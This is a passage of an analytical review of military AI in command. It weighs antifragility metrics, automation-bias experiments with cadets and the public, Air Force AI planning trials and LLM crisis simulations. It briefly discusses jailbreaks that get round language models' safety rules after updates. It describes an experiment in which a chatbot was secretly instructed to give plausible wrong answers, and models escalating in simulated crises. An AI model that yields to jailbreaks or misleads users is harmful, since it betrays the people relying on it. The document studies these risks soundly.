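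A commander would surely prefer D, which never falls below 0.90, but A gets the higher score because it started badly and had more room to improve. The units may also matter. Suppose a headquarters recovers from three disruptions in 50, 40 and 25 minutes. If α uses the absolute change in the recovery rate, α is 1.01 when the rate is per minute and 1.60 when the rate is per hour.

The tool's own demonstration ran into the first of these problems. It compared four programs that identify gases in a pipeline while the sensors slowly wear out. One program, trained once and never updated, was always less than 80 percent accurate and got worse over time, yet it received the highest antifragility score under both methods tried for finding dips. A program that kept updating itself was among the most accurate, but it scored lowest under one method. Under the other, it had only one dip, so the tool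 could not calculate a score. Koenig and colleagues conclude that a simple score of this kind may not be enough.

An army could still use the tool to plot how its headquarters handles successive disruptions, as long as it reported the level of performance along with α and kept the disruptions equally hard.

### CAFE and teams of language models

RESMETRIC measures change over several shocks. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) examines whether a system's response to stress contains anything the system could learn from. The paper tests its framework, CAFE, on teams of language-model agents, so in that respect CAFE is closer to A3IC2 than RESMETRIC is.

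The agents assessed risks at imaginary banks. The researchers wrote 50 clean prompts and made ten harder versions of each by adding four kinds of stress in varying amounts: contradictory claims, too much detail, ambiguous references, and out-of-date figures, all of which a headquarters faces on an ordinary day of fighting.

One experiment compared a single model with four ways of organising several calls to a model. In the hierarchy, specialists report to a model that combines their work. In the debate, an optimist and a pessimist argue before an arbitrator. The adaptive version starts with a debate and can call for a stricter summary if the answer loses coherence. In the ensemble, three analysts work separately and another model builds a consensus. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 on four qualities, including coherence and how well the answer resolved contradictions.

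To calculate the statistic, the researchers first fit a model for each arrangement that predicts the judge's scores from the amounts of stress in the prompt. They then run the model backwards to estimate from the scores how much stress each answer seems to reflect. The "distributional Jensen Gap" is the difference between the spread of these estimates and the spread of the stress they actually applied. With the formula they chose, it is the total variance of the estimates minus the total variance of the applied stress. For example, if the applied amounts of one stress were 0.4 and 0.6 (variance 0.01) and the estimates were 0.3 and 0.7 (variance 0.04), the gap would be 0.03.

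| Arrangement | Quality, clean prompts | Quality, stressed prompts | Drop | Jensen Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.83 | 0.57 | 31.8% | 0.079 |
| Hierarchy | 0.81 | 0.55 | 32.8% | 0.087 |
| Debate | 0.83 | 0.55 | 33.7% | 0.078 |
| Adaptive | 0.82 | 0.55 | 32.6% | 0.081 |
| Ensemble | 0.84 | 0.54 | 35.4% | 0.098 |

All five arrangements did about a third worse under stress, and all had a positive gap. De la Chica and colleagues call this "antifragility-compatible", meaning that the answers vary with stress in a structured way that some later learning process might use. They say explicitly that CAFE does not detect improvement. No arrangement learned from one prompt to the next, and the researchers covered only one subject.

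Even the more modest conclusion is open to doubt, because some of the gap may be noise. Errors in the estimates would also spread them out, and the fitted models explained, on average, less than half of the variation in the judge's scores. The researchers resampled their data to check that the gap did not depend on particular prompts, but resampling would not remove an error that spreads out the estimates in every sample.

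The gap also differs from convexity in Taleb's sense, which concerns whether varied stress produces better results than steady stress. CAFE's gap compares only amounts of stress, not results, so the ensemble could have both the largest gap and the largest drop in quality. As a next experiment, de la Chica and colleagues propose letting the agents adapt, for example by sending contradictory cases to a debate, and checking whether quality rises over time.

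### The case for antifragile AI safety

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, want AI safety researchers to stop treating a fixed test before release as lasting proof that a model is robust. They argue that threats change after the test, that every model of the world leaves out some rare disasters, and that a system never exposed to new challenges gets worse at handling them. They recommend testing under controlled stress throughout a system's life, mostly in simulations or on a small scale.

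Their definition of antifragility starts from a "robustness gap", the difference in real value between the best possible plan and the plan that looks best in a flawed model. Suppose a headquarters' software scores plan A at 100 and plan B at 90, so the commander chooses A. If A is really worth 50 and B is worth at least 85, the gap is at least 35. More practice at optimising within the same model would not close the gap, because the model overvalues A.

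They call a system antifragile if its average gap falls as people update the model, and fragile if the average rises. This test is easy to apply in a simulation where the true values are known, but the average can keep falling even after an update that makes the gap larger. For example, if the gaps after three updates are 10, 2 and 5, the running averages are 10, 6 and about 5.7. The definition also doesn't require a convex payoff, so it covers only learning, which is half of what Flowerday and colleagues require.

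Jin and Lee prove that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, someone could construct a distorted model whose best plan is disastrous. This is weaker than their claim that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems, because it doesn't show that a particular headquarters has such a model. But an enemy would be trying to give it one, so the possibility is harder to dismiss in war than in most other fields.

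They also concede that nobody yet knows how to shrink the gap reliably when disasters are rare and opponents adapt faster than the system does. Both conditions apply fairly well to a theatre headquarters.

### Do the gains carry over to new kinds of shock?

AI developers already have a procedure that resembles A3IC2's chaos team. People write examples that fool a model, developers train a new version on those examples, and people try to fool that version. Jin and Lee cite two projects that work this way. Adversarial NLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, and Dynabench is a platform for collecting examples that fool models. Jin and Lee say these rounds improve models but count them as only part of antifragility, because much of the work is patching one weakness after another.

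A model trained on past attacks may be vulnerable to new ones. Jin and Lee note that new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a language model's safety rules, often appear within days of an update. The updates may still have taught the model something general, since attackers keep searching until they find a prompt that works. Counting the attempts they need would help measure any improvement. If attackers needed 20 attempts to break one version and 2,000 to break the next, the model would have become harder to break even though both versions eventually failed.

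Netflix had a similar experience. Its engineers made one service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. But in a separate incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. Basiri and colleagues (2019) cite this as an example of a failure their tool could not imitate, because the tool could cause only one type of error at each point. The two failures might look the same to a viewer, but passing the test for one did not show that the system could handle the other.

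These cases and the Amazon restart suggest that gains from one shock carry over to another when both call for the same response. Replacing a failed machine, for example, works regardless of why it failed. Deception is harder to practise for, because each new trick may call for a different response.

### Machines modified between battles

The nearest military parallel is *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, in the *Australian Army Journal*. West, Keene and colleagues propose that armies change their robots and AI between engagements, using lessons from the last one. They think adapting during a fight is unrealistic with current technology, and set a target of 24 to 72 hours for producing, checking and delivering an update.

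In 2022, Russian forces reportedly began using camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian soldiers sent new pictures to volunteer engineers, who retrained the software and within days issued a patch that let the drones find Russian positions again. In a NATO exercise, jamming cut the radio links to a unit's robotic vehicles, and technicians fitted the vehicles overnight with radios on other frequencies and an optical link.

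Both repairs are impressive, but they mostly restored an ability the enemy had taken away. To show that the drones had gained from the shock, someone would have to test the old and patched software against a third kind of camouflage. The patched version might do better because it has seen more variety, or it might have become worse at spotting soldiers without camouflage.

In their other example, US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. West and colleagues say these tricks would have failed on later days if engineers had retrained the system on the new footage. That is plausible for these particular tricks, but nobody tested it, and the Marines would presumably have tried others.

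West and colleagues warn that units which arrange their own quick software patches may end up with incompatible versions, and that nobody may have checked the quality of the changes. They want a dedicated support unit with authority to make changes within approved limits, as electronic warfare specialists already do when they update the lists of enemy radar signals that aircraft carry. The Australian forces have no such unit for AI, and no standard way to change its software quickly in the field.

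Drone software is also easier to improve after failures than software for a headquarters. A drone crew can find out within hours that its software has missed a tank and photograph the tank for the next round of training. A theatre staff rarely gets such quick feedback on its reading of an enemy general, and what it learns may not apply to the next one.

### What would a convincing test look like?

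An army could begin with 40 staffs of similar experience, all using the same software. It would measure how each staff handles several shocks, then randomly split the staffs into two equal groups. For six months, one group would train with deliberately introduced failures while the other spent the same number of hours on ordinary exercises. All 40 staffs would then face both the kinds of shocks the first group had practised and kinds neither group had seen. Outsiders would write the new ones and keep them secret until the test.

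Suppose the army measures the share of a mission's value that each shock destroys, and gets these averages:

| Training | Practised kinds, before | Practised kinds, after | New kinds, before | New kinds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate failures | 40% | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Ordinary exercises | 40% | 34% | 40% | 34% |

On the practised kinds of failure, the first group improved by 20 points and the control group by 6, so training with failures added 14 points. On the new kinds, it added only 1 point. These staffs would have learned some useful drills, but little that would prepare them for a surprise. If the first group's last figure were 20 percent instead of 33, the case for A3IC2 would be much stronger.

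The control group matters because staffs improve with any practice and a supplier may update the software halfway through the test. Without a control group, an army that saw losses on new shocks fall from 40 to 33 percent might credit the chaos team with the whole 7-point drop.

Engineers can also test the software more strictly by saving a copy before the six months begin, then running the old and new versions against the same thousand simulated shocks. This comparison would not test the people, who cannot be copied and who change jobs. Retesting the headquarters a year later, after some of the officers have moved on, would show how much of the improvement it had kept.

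Smaller losses would show learning, but not convexity. To test for convexity, the army would also have to vary the severity of the shocks while keeping the average the same. It might cut the data link for four hours on each of two days for some staffs, and for eight hours on only one of the two days for others. If the staffs with the eight-hour cut consistently achieved more, they would be gaining from variation over that range. Most would probably achieve less, since a longer cut gives an enemy more time to exploit it.

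Even this test would provide little evidence about the rarest disasters. Forty staffs facing five shocks each make 200 trials. A failure that happens once in 1,000 trials would have about an 18 percent chance of appearing at least once.

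## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

A trial with 40 staffs would be expensive. It is cheaper to test only whether people notice when software gives them bad advice, and most plans for AI in command depend on whether they do. Officials promise that commanders using Agent Network will stay in charge of every decision, but that protects against bad advice only if commanders recognise it as bad.

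### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow machine advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement.

Suppose software gives an officer 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and the officer can't tell which. At first the officer follows 80 percent of them. After a lecture on automation bias, the officer follows only 50 percent. The first number in each cell comes from before the lecture and the second from after it:

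| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (90 cases) | Correct use: 72, then 45 | Algorithm aversion: 18, then 45 |
| Advice is wrong (10 cases) | Automation bias: 8, then 5 | Correct rejection: 2, then 5 |

The lecture prevents three cases of following wrong advice but causes 27 cases of rejecting right advice, so it does more good than harm only if the first mistake is more than nine times as harmful as the second. That may well be true when the software recommends a strike, but probably not when it warns of an incoming missile.

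To reduce both mistakes, the officer has to get better at telling good advice from bad, for example by checking the drone footage. A low rate of automation bias is weak evidence of this skill by itself, since an officer who ignored the machine completely would have a rate of zero.

### A test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer.

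The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still undergoing testing and training, and whether its advice was right. People changed their answers after 23 percent of the recommendations. They followed a fully trained human more readily than a fully trained algorithm, but among advisers still in training they preferred the algorithm.

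Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that how often people changed their answers after an algorithm's recommendation varied with how much they already knew about AI, as measured by a short quiz and questions about their experience. After adjusting for other traits, they estimated that people with the least background changed their answers after 20 percent of recommendations. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They conclude that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount. If so, a short introductory course could leave officers more prone to automation bias than no course.

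The data give only moderate support to this reading. The study did not randomly assign people to learn about AI, and only 25 of about 9,000 participants knew enough to answer both quiz questions correctly. The curve also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A separate analysis of people who had done badly during practice is more useful because it measures whether their changes helped. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the changes were improvements, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

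Most participants were also poor at the task, so they had good reason to take advice. They got an average of 2.65 practice rounds right out of five, and guessing would average 2.5.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Of the 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, 236 took part, for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course marks. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

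They saw reasons to expect either result. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might rely too much on machines, but West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and how to use it responsibly.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, all conditions | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer after advice from an algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
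| Changed answer when the adviser was fully trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with an algorithm | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the algorithm was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public. The paper does not explain why these rates are higher, but the ratio between the groups is similar.

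Cadets paid attention to how well trained the adviser was, while the public hardly did. The cadets' approach would usually be sensible outside a laboratory, but it didn't help here because the researchers made better and worse trained advisers wrong equally often.

The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. They leave out people whose wrong first answer matched the algorithm's advice. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets would have ended up with the right answer in about 69 percent of the rounds with wrong advice, and the public in about 34 percent. A cadet's check would then let through nearly one machine error in three. The true shares of right answers are probably lower, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

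The paper's result on algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds with an algorithm, and the public in 45.1 percent, so cadets seem to have been about as averse as the public. But only about half of the advice was correct, so these figures would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice.

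A more likely explanation is that the count includes people who never disagreed with the algorithm. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it, and their total of 1,592 rounds for the public is about the number expected if they included every easier round with an algorithm. A participant who was right, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as averse. Because the cadets' first answers were right more often, this would inflate their aversion figure more than the public's, and they may have been less averse than the public.

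Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the cadets more careful. The cadets were better at the task than the people who did it in an online survey, knew more about AI, included more men and took the test three years later, when chatbots were much more common. The difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. But in the same analysis, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which fits poorly with the idea that learning about AI protects people. The cadets may also have taken the test more seriously.

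A better test would be to train a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets and compare them with the other half. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military average.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reports three experiments in which people followed wrong advice much more often. The 1,372 participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

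Participants could ask a chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent if it was wrong. Across all three experiments, they followed 73.2 percent of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

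These rates make the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because they cover only people who chose to ask, many of whom were presumably unsure, and because people often reach the chatbot's wrong answer without help. Accuracy is a better measure. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, so a faulty chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

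People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3 for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not reliably fall among people who happened to be given more wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reported the increase as 11.7 percent, but it was 11.7 points, or about 18 percent. Misplaced confidence could do further harm in a headquarters, where a commander may judge a recommendation partly by how sure the staff officer sounds.

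Another experiment, described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, used a model that was usually wrong. Without the model, accuracy was 27 percent and the share of people who admitted they didn't know was 44 percent. With it, the figures were 9 and 3 percent, and paying people for accuracy raised them only to 16 and 8 percent. Losing the answer "I don't know" would matter in command, because it leads a commander to send another patrol.

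### What the 30-second limit did

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, applied the results to war. According to Gupta, people followed the AI about three quarters of the time when it was wrong, and the time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty AI instead of overriding it.

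The first figure matches the paper. The second also appears in the paper but is misleading without context. In the experiment itself, people followed 72.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers with the time limit and 74.6 percent without it, so the limit had no clear effect on how often they followed bad advice.

The tripling comes from a combined analysis of all three experiments. It compares people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and found the right one, and excludes those who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. The estimate is 3.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a nearly tenfold one.

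Most of the change came after people rejected the chatbot's answer. With the time limit, the share who rejected a wrong answer and found the right one fell from about 18 percent to 6 percent. The share who rejected it and were still wrong rose from about 6 percent to 14 percent, perhaps partly because the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a plan might have a similar problem, since objecting takes much less time than working out a better plan.

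In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group, and followed 92.2 percent of its right ones, compared with 87.6 percent. Unlike the lecture in the earlier example, this reduced both kinds of mistake. Shaw and Nave did not test the payment and the feedback separately. If the feedback caused most of the improvement, a theatre headquarters could not easily copy it, because its own feedback is so slow.

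The Wharton and West Point figures are not directly comparable. The cadets' rate includes every easier round with wrong advice, even those where the advice matched their own first answer, while the Wharton rate includes only people who had asked for help. The cadets also had to answer before they saw any advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it. A headquarters could easily try having analysts label a vehicle before they see the software's label, though neither study tested whether the order matters.

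### Interfaces, training and organisations

Automation bias also depends on the machine and on the organisation that uses it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses accidents to trace these causes.

Some accidents happen because users overestimate what a system can do. Tesla's Autopilot helps drive a car but needs an attentive driver. In 2016 a driver who was watching a film and had ignored several alerts died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them new software with more prominent alerts. It provided a written summary but no training, and US regulators opened another investigation four months later. The CSET report recommends that users meet a standard of understanding before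 they operate such systems.

Training is not enough if the interface is confusing. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and it crashed into the Atlantic. The computer warned them of the stall, but it also gave so many other alerts that they struggled to understand what was happening. Automation had made stalls rare, so pilots also had little practice handling them.

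Airbus aircraft block commands that would take them outside safe limits, while Boeing aircraft warn the pilot but let the pilot overrule them. Both makers have good safety records, and the report does not conclude that either the pilot or the computer should always have final authority. Problems arise when a system stops behaving as its users expect. Boeing added software to its 737 Max that could push the nose down to prevent a stall, but told pilots too little about it. Two crashes killed 346 people, and investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing had assumed they would.

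Organisations can also teach people to trust a machine too much or too little. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two similar air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS. Their crews worked under very different rules, and both made fatal mistakes. An army could also order its staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, as noted in the West Point study. Staff who obeyed would follow bad advice even if they had no bias of their own, and training them individually would do little to help.

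Accident histories show clearly how a failure happened, but they leave out the many times people were right to rely on automation. The report says that automation has made flying safer overall, so its evidence makes a stronger case for improving interfaces and training than for using less automation.

### How a headquarters differs

Conditions in the experiments differed from those in a headquarters in several ways. The participants risked at most a small payment or bonus. The cadets' test took a median of 12 minutes, too short for anyone to become exhausted. Everyone worked alone, whereas a staff officer has colleagues who might notice a mistake or make it harder to object. None of the studies tested experienced commanders, who may be better at recognising bad advice, or more attached to their own first answer. Planning trials with serving staff come closer to real conditions.

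About half of the machine advice in the West Point and Wharton experiments was wrong, and no army would knowingly use software with that error rate. Zerilli and colleagues argued that people watch systems less closely when they are reliable, and a research review cited in the West Point study supports them. Suppose one program is wrong in 500 of 1,000 recommendations and its users catch two thirds of the mistakes, so about 167 get through. A better program is wrong only ten times, but its users have come to trust it and catch only two of the mistakes, so eight get through. A headquarters using the better program is much safer on an ordinary day, but its human check provides less protection against a rare disaster.

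The aircraft test also could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice, so the test had no equivalent of a report that software ranks too low for anyone to read.

In the harder rounds of the test, one identifying feature was completely hidden, which made the advice impossible to check. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in these rounds than in the easier ones. The West Point researchers left the harder rounds out of their count of automation bias because people could not check the advice. Much of the advice a commander receives, such as a forecast of an enemy general's plans, is just as hard to check.

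## Planning trials and simulated crises

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving personnel in a series of two-week events in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies write software during each event, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room, use it in a simulated battle. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each trial in 2025 covered one. Most of the public results are headline figures that the Air Force announced itself.

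### The three trials of 2025

In the first trial, in April 2025, crews of American and Canadian battle managers had to decide what to do about things that appeared on the battlefield, such as whether to attack, rescue or resupply them. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with new software written by four companies and a military team. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official announcement, reports that the average decision took a seventh as long with the software. It also reports that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

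The crews used the software only after practising on a similar scenario, so practice may explain some of the gain, though it is unlikely to account for a sevenfold change. The Air Force could have checked by giving half the crews the software first.

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the trial, said the software made errors about as often as people did. At the same error rate, though, producing more solutions means producing more bad ones. If one in ten is wrong, thirty solutions from the software would include three bad ones, compared with one in a crew's ten, and the crew would have less time to find them. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the aim is an AI staff officer that drafts plans, not an AI commander, so somebody still has to catch those errors.

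The second trial, in July, tested the choice of the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and a military team took part. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, far more than anyone could read. The software ranked them, so the quality of the top few matters most, but the Air Force did not announce it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said that error rates were again similar to people's. At one company, a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

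Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. He gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An experienced officer would probably notice this error in a single plan, but might miss it in one of 300. By Claude's times, the software was about 120 times as fast as the operators, whereas Ohlund told DefenseScoop it was 16 times as fast, so the two officers were presumably measuring different things.

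The software could also suggest options the crews would not have considered. The scenario included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites, which most of the battle managers had never trained with. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he would automatically send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, even when a space system could do it without endangering a crew.

The third trial, in September, required complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable" and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

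### Who prepared the data

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on how well each missile and jammer worked. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company whose tool scored 97 percent had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. The comparison of one minute with 19 minutes leaves out the time this preparation took.

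The organisers also deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship drifting at sea. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the trial was unclassified, the crews worked with approximations of the networks and data they knew. The 48 percent is therefore a fair measure of how people perform when they face unfamiliar problems in a hurry, as happens in war, but an experienced joint staff would probably do better.

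The comparison also sets the best of seven tools against people in general, which could inflate the best score a little. If all seven tools really produced viable plans 90 percent of the time and each submitted 30 plans, there would be about a 76 percent chance that at least one scored 97 percent or more by luck. But this effect could not explain the gap between 97 and 48 percent.

### Why a viable plan can still fail

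According to War on the Rocks, "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A bombing plan, for example, is viable if the bombers can reach the target, the tankers can meet them on the way and the weapons suit the job, but it may still fail because the enemy has a plan too.

Suppose software offers ten viable plans for an air raid, and all ten send the bombers through a southern corridor to save fuel. An enemy with similar software could predict the route and move its missiles there. A human crew might offer three plans, of which two run short of fuel and the third succeeds by approaching from the north. The software would score 100 percent for viability and the crew 33 percent.

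A headquarters also needs only one good plan at a time. If each of a crew's three plans has a 48 percent chance of being viable, and their faults are independent, at least one will be viable 86 percent of the time. The crew still has to work out which one, so a tool that checks human plans for fuel and timing might be as useful as one that writes them.

The simulation also could not fully model weather, so staff manually announced effects such as airfield closures. The third trial may therefore have given the software few chances to repeat its earlier mistake with infrared weapons and cloud. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but that result also comes from a setting with clear, checked data.

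Goecks and Waytowich scored machine-written plans before the Air Force did. In 2024 they tested COA-GPT, an experimental planner built on language models. Drinkall (2025) reports in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that they measured its speed, how well its plans matched strategic aims, and how it responded to a commander's input in a simulated operation. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, uses COA-GPT as a case study and warns against relying too much on such measures.

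Gallitelli's main historical example is the body count in Vietnam. Under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the number to please their superiors, and it was a poor indicator of the enemy's determination to keep fighting. Only 2 percent of American commanders later called the body count an effective measure, according to a history by General Douglas Kinnard. Viability is a better measure, since a plan without enough fuel will fail. But companies that compete on viability have a reason to write software that produces safe, conventional plans, which an enemy can predict more easily.

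A stronger test would have officers play the enemy and react as they liked. They would face some plans written by people and some written by software, without knowing which was which. The Air Force would need to run many of these battles, because a poor plan can win by luck.

### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in a trial called MASH. One recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons for doing it, and the third built the full course of action. Different companies supplied the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. A captain quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) says that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could do five or six in that time.

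The announcement gave no viability figures. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled the previous results. Viability matters more in a chain of tools because each one builds on the last one's output. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right 73 percent of the time. Breaking Defense notes that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out. Even if each step were right 97 percent of the time, all 13 would be right only 67 percent of the time unless someone caught the errors along the way.

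A Space Force officer led the crew in another DASH trial in July 2026. Henley's U.S. Air Force article, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, describes the task as building tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the battle. Ohlund says in the article that the trials are moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer and will continue to draw on game theory, the study of choices that depend on what an opponent does. These problems are much closer to the decisions that worried Simpson and colleagues, but they are also harder to score, and the article included no performance figures.

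Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools in the third trial was ready for operational use. Agent Network is meant to give commanders options just as quickly, so the lack of published results from tests against realistic opposition is becoming more important.

### Two Army exercises

The Air Force trials mostly measured what the software produced. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes what happened to the people who used such software in two Army exercises in July 2025. Both groups had Donovan, a Scale AI planning system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

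In a wargame about the Pacific, the organisers at first discouraged a team of staff officers from using Donovan because of problems in earlier experiments. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan, which looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, but one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

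This is a realistic case of automation bias among trained staff who could talk to one another. The Air Force's viability score is meant to detect this kind of error. A tool with carefully prepared data on fuel and forces might have avoided the mistake that a general model made with less information.

In the other exercise, Army strategists on an introductory course had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. They settled on a policy far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so in this case they did not stick to the software's initial advice. But they never considered Taiwan, and Donovan did not suggest it. The lead instructor noticed the omission because students had stopped mentioning Taiwan once it was less prominent in the news.

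One exercise with one older model cannot establish Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion, similar to Hunter and Bowen's, that language models cannot perform abduction. The model missed Taiwan, but so did a whole class of strategists, and neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. The exercise better supports the narrower claim that software working from a staff's own documents may overlook the same things as the staff.

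Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They recommend that planners think a problem through before consulting the software, and that instructors make models fail during training so that officers see the models' limits. Both measures take few resources, and the Army could test them by having some teams write down a plan before asking the software for one.

### Language models as national leaders

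Planning tools recommend ways to carry out a mission someone else has chosen. Other researchers have let language models make the political choices as well, by putting them in charge of countries in simulated crises.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had ordinary commercial models play eight nations in simulated crises and scored how far each model escalated over time. Several tended to escalate, which raised the worry that an AI adviser might recommend aggression. Those models are now several generations old, but later researchers have built on the method.

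Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate simulation for *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played two-player games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

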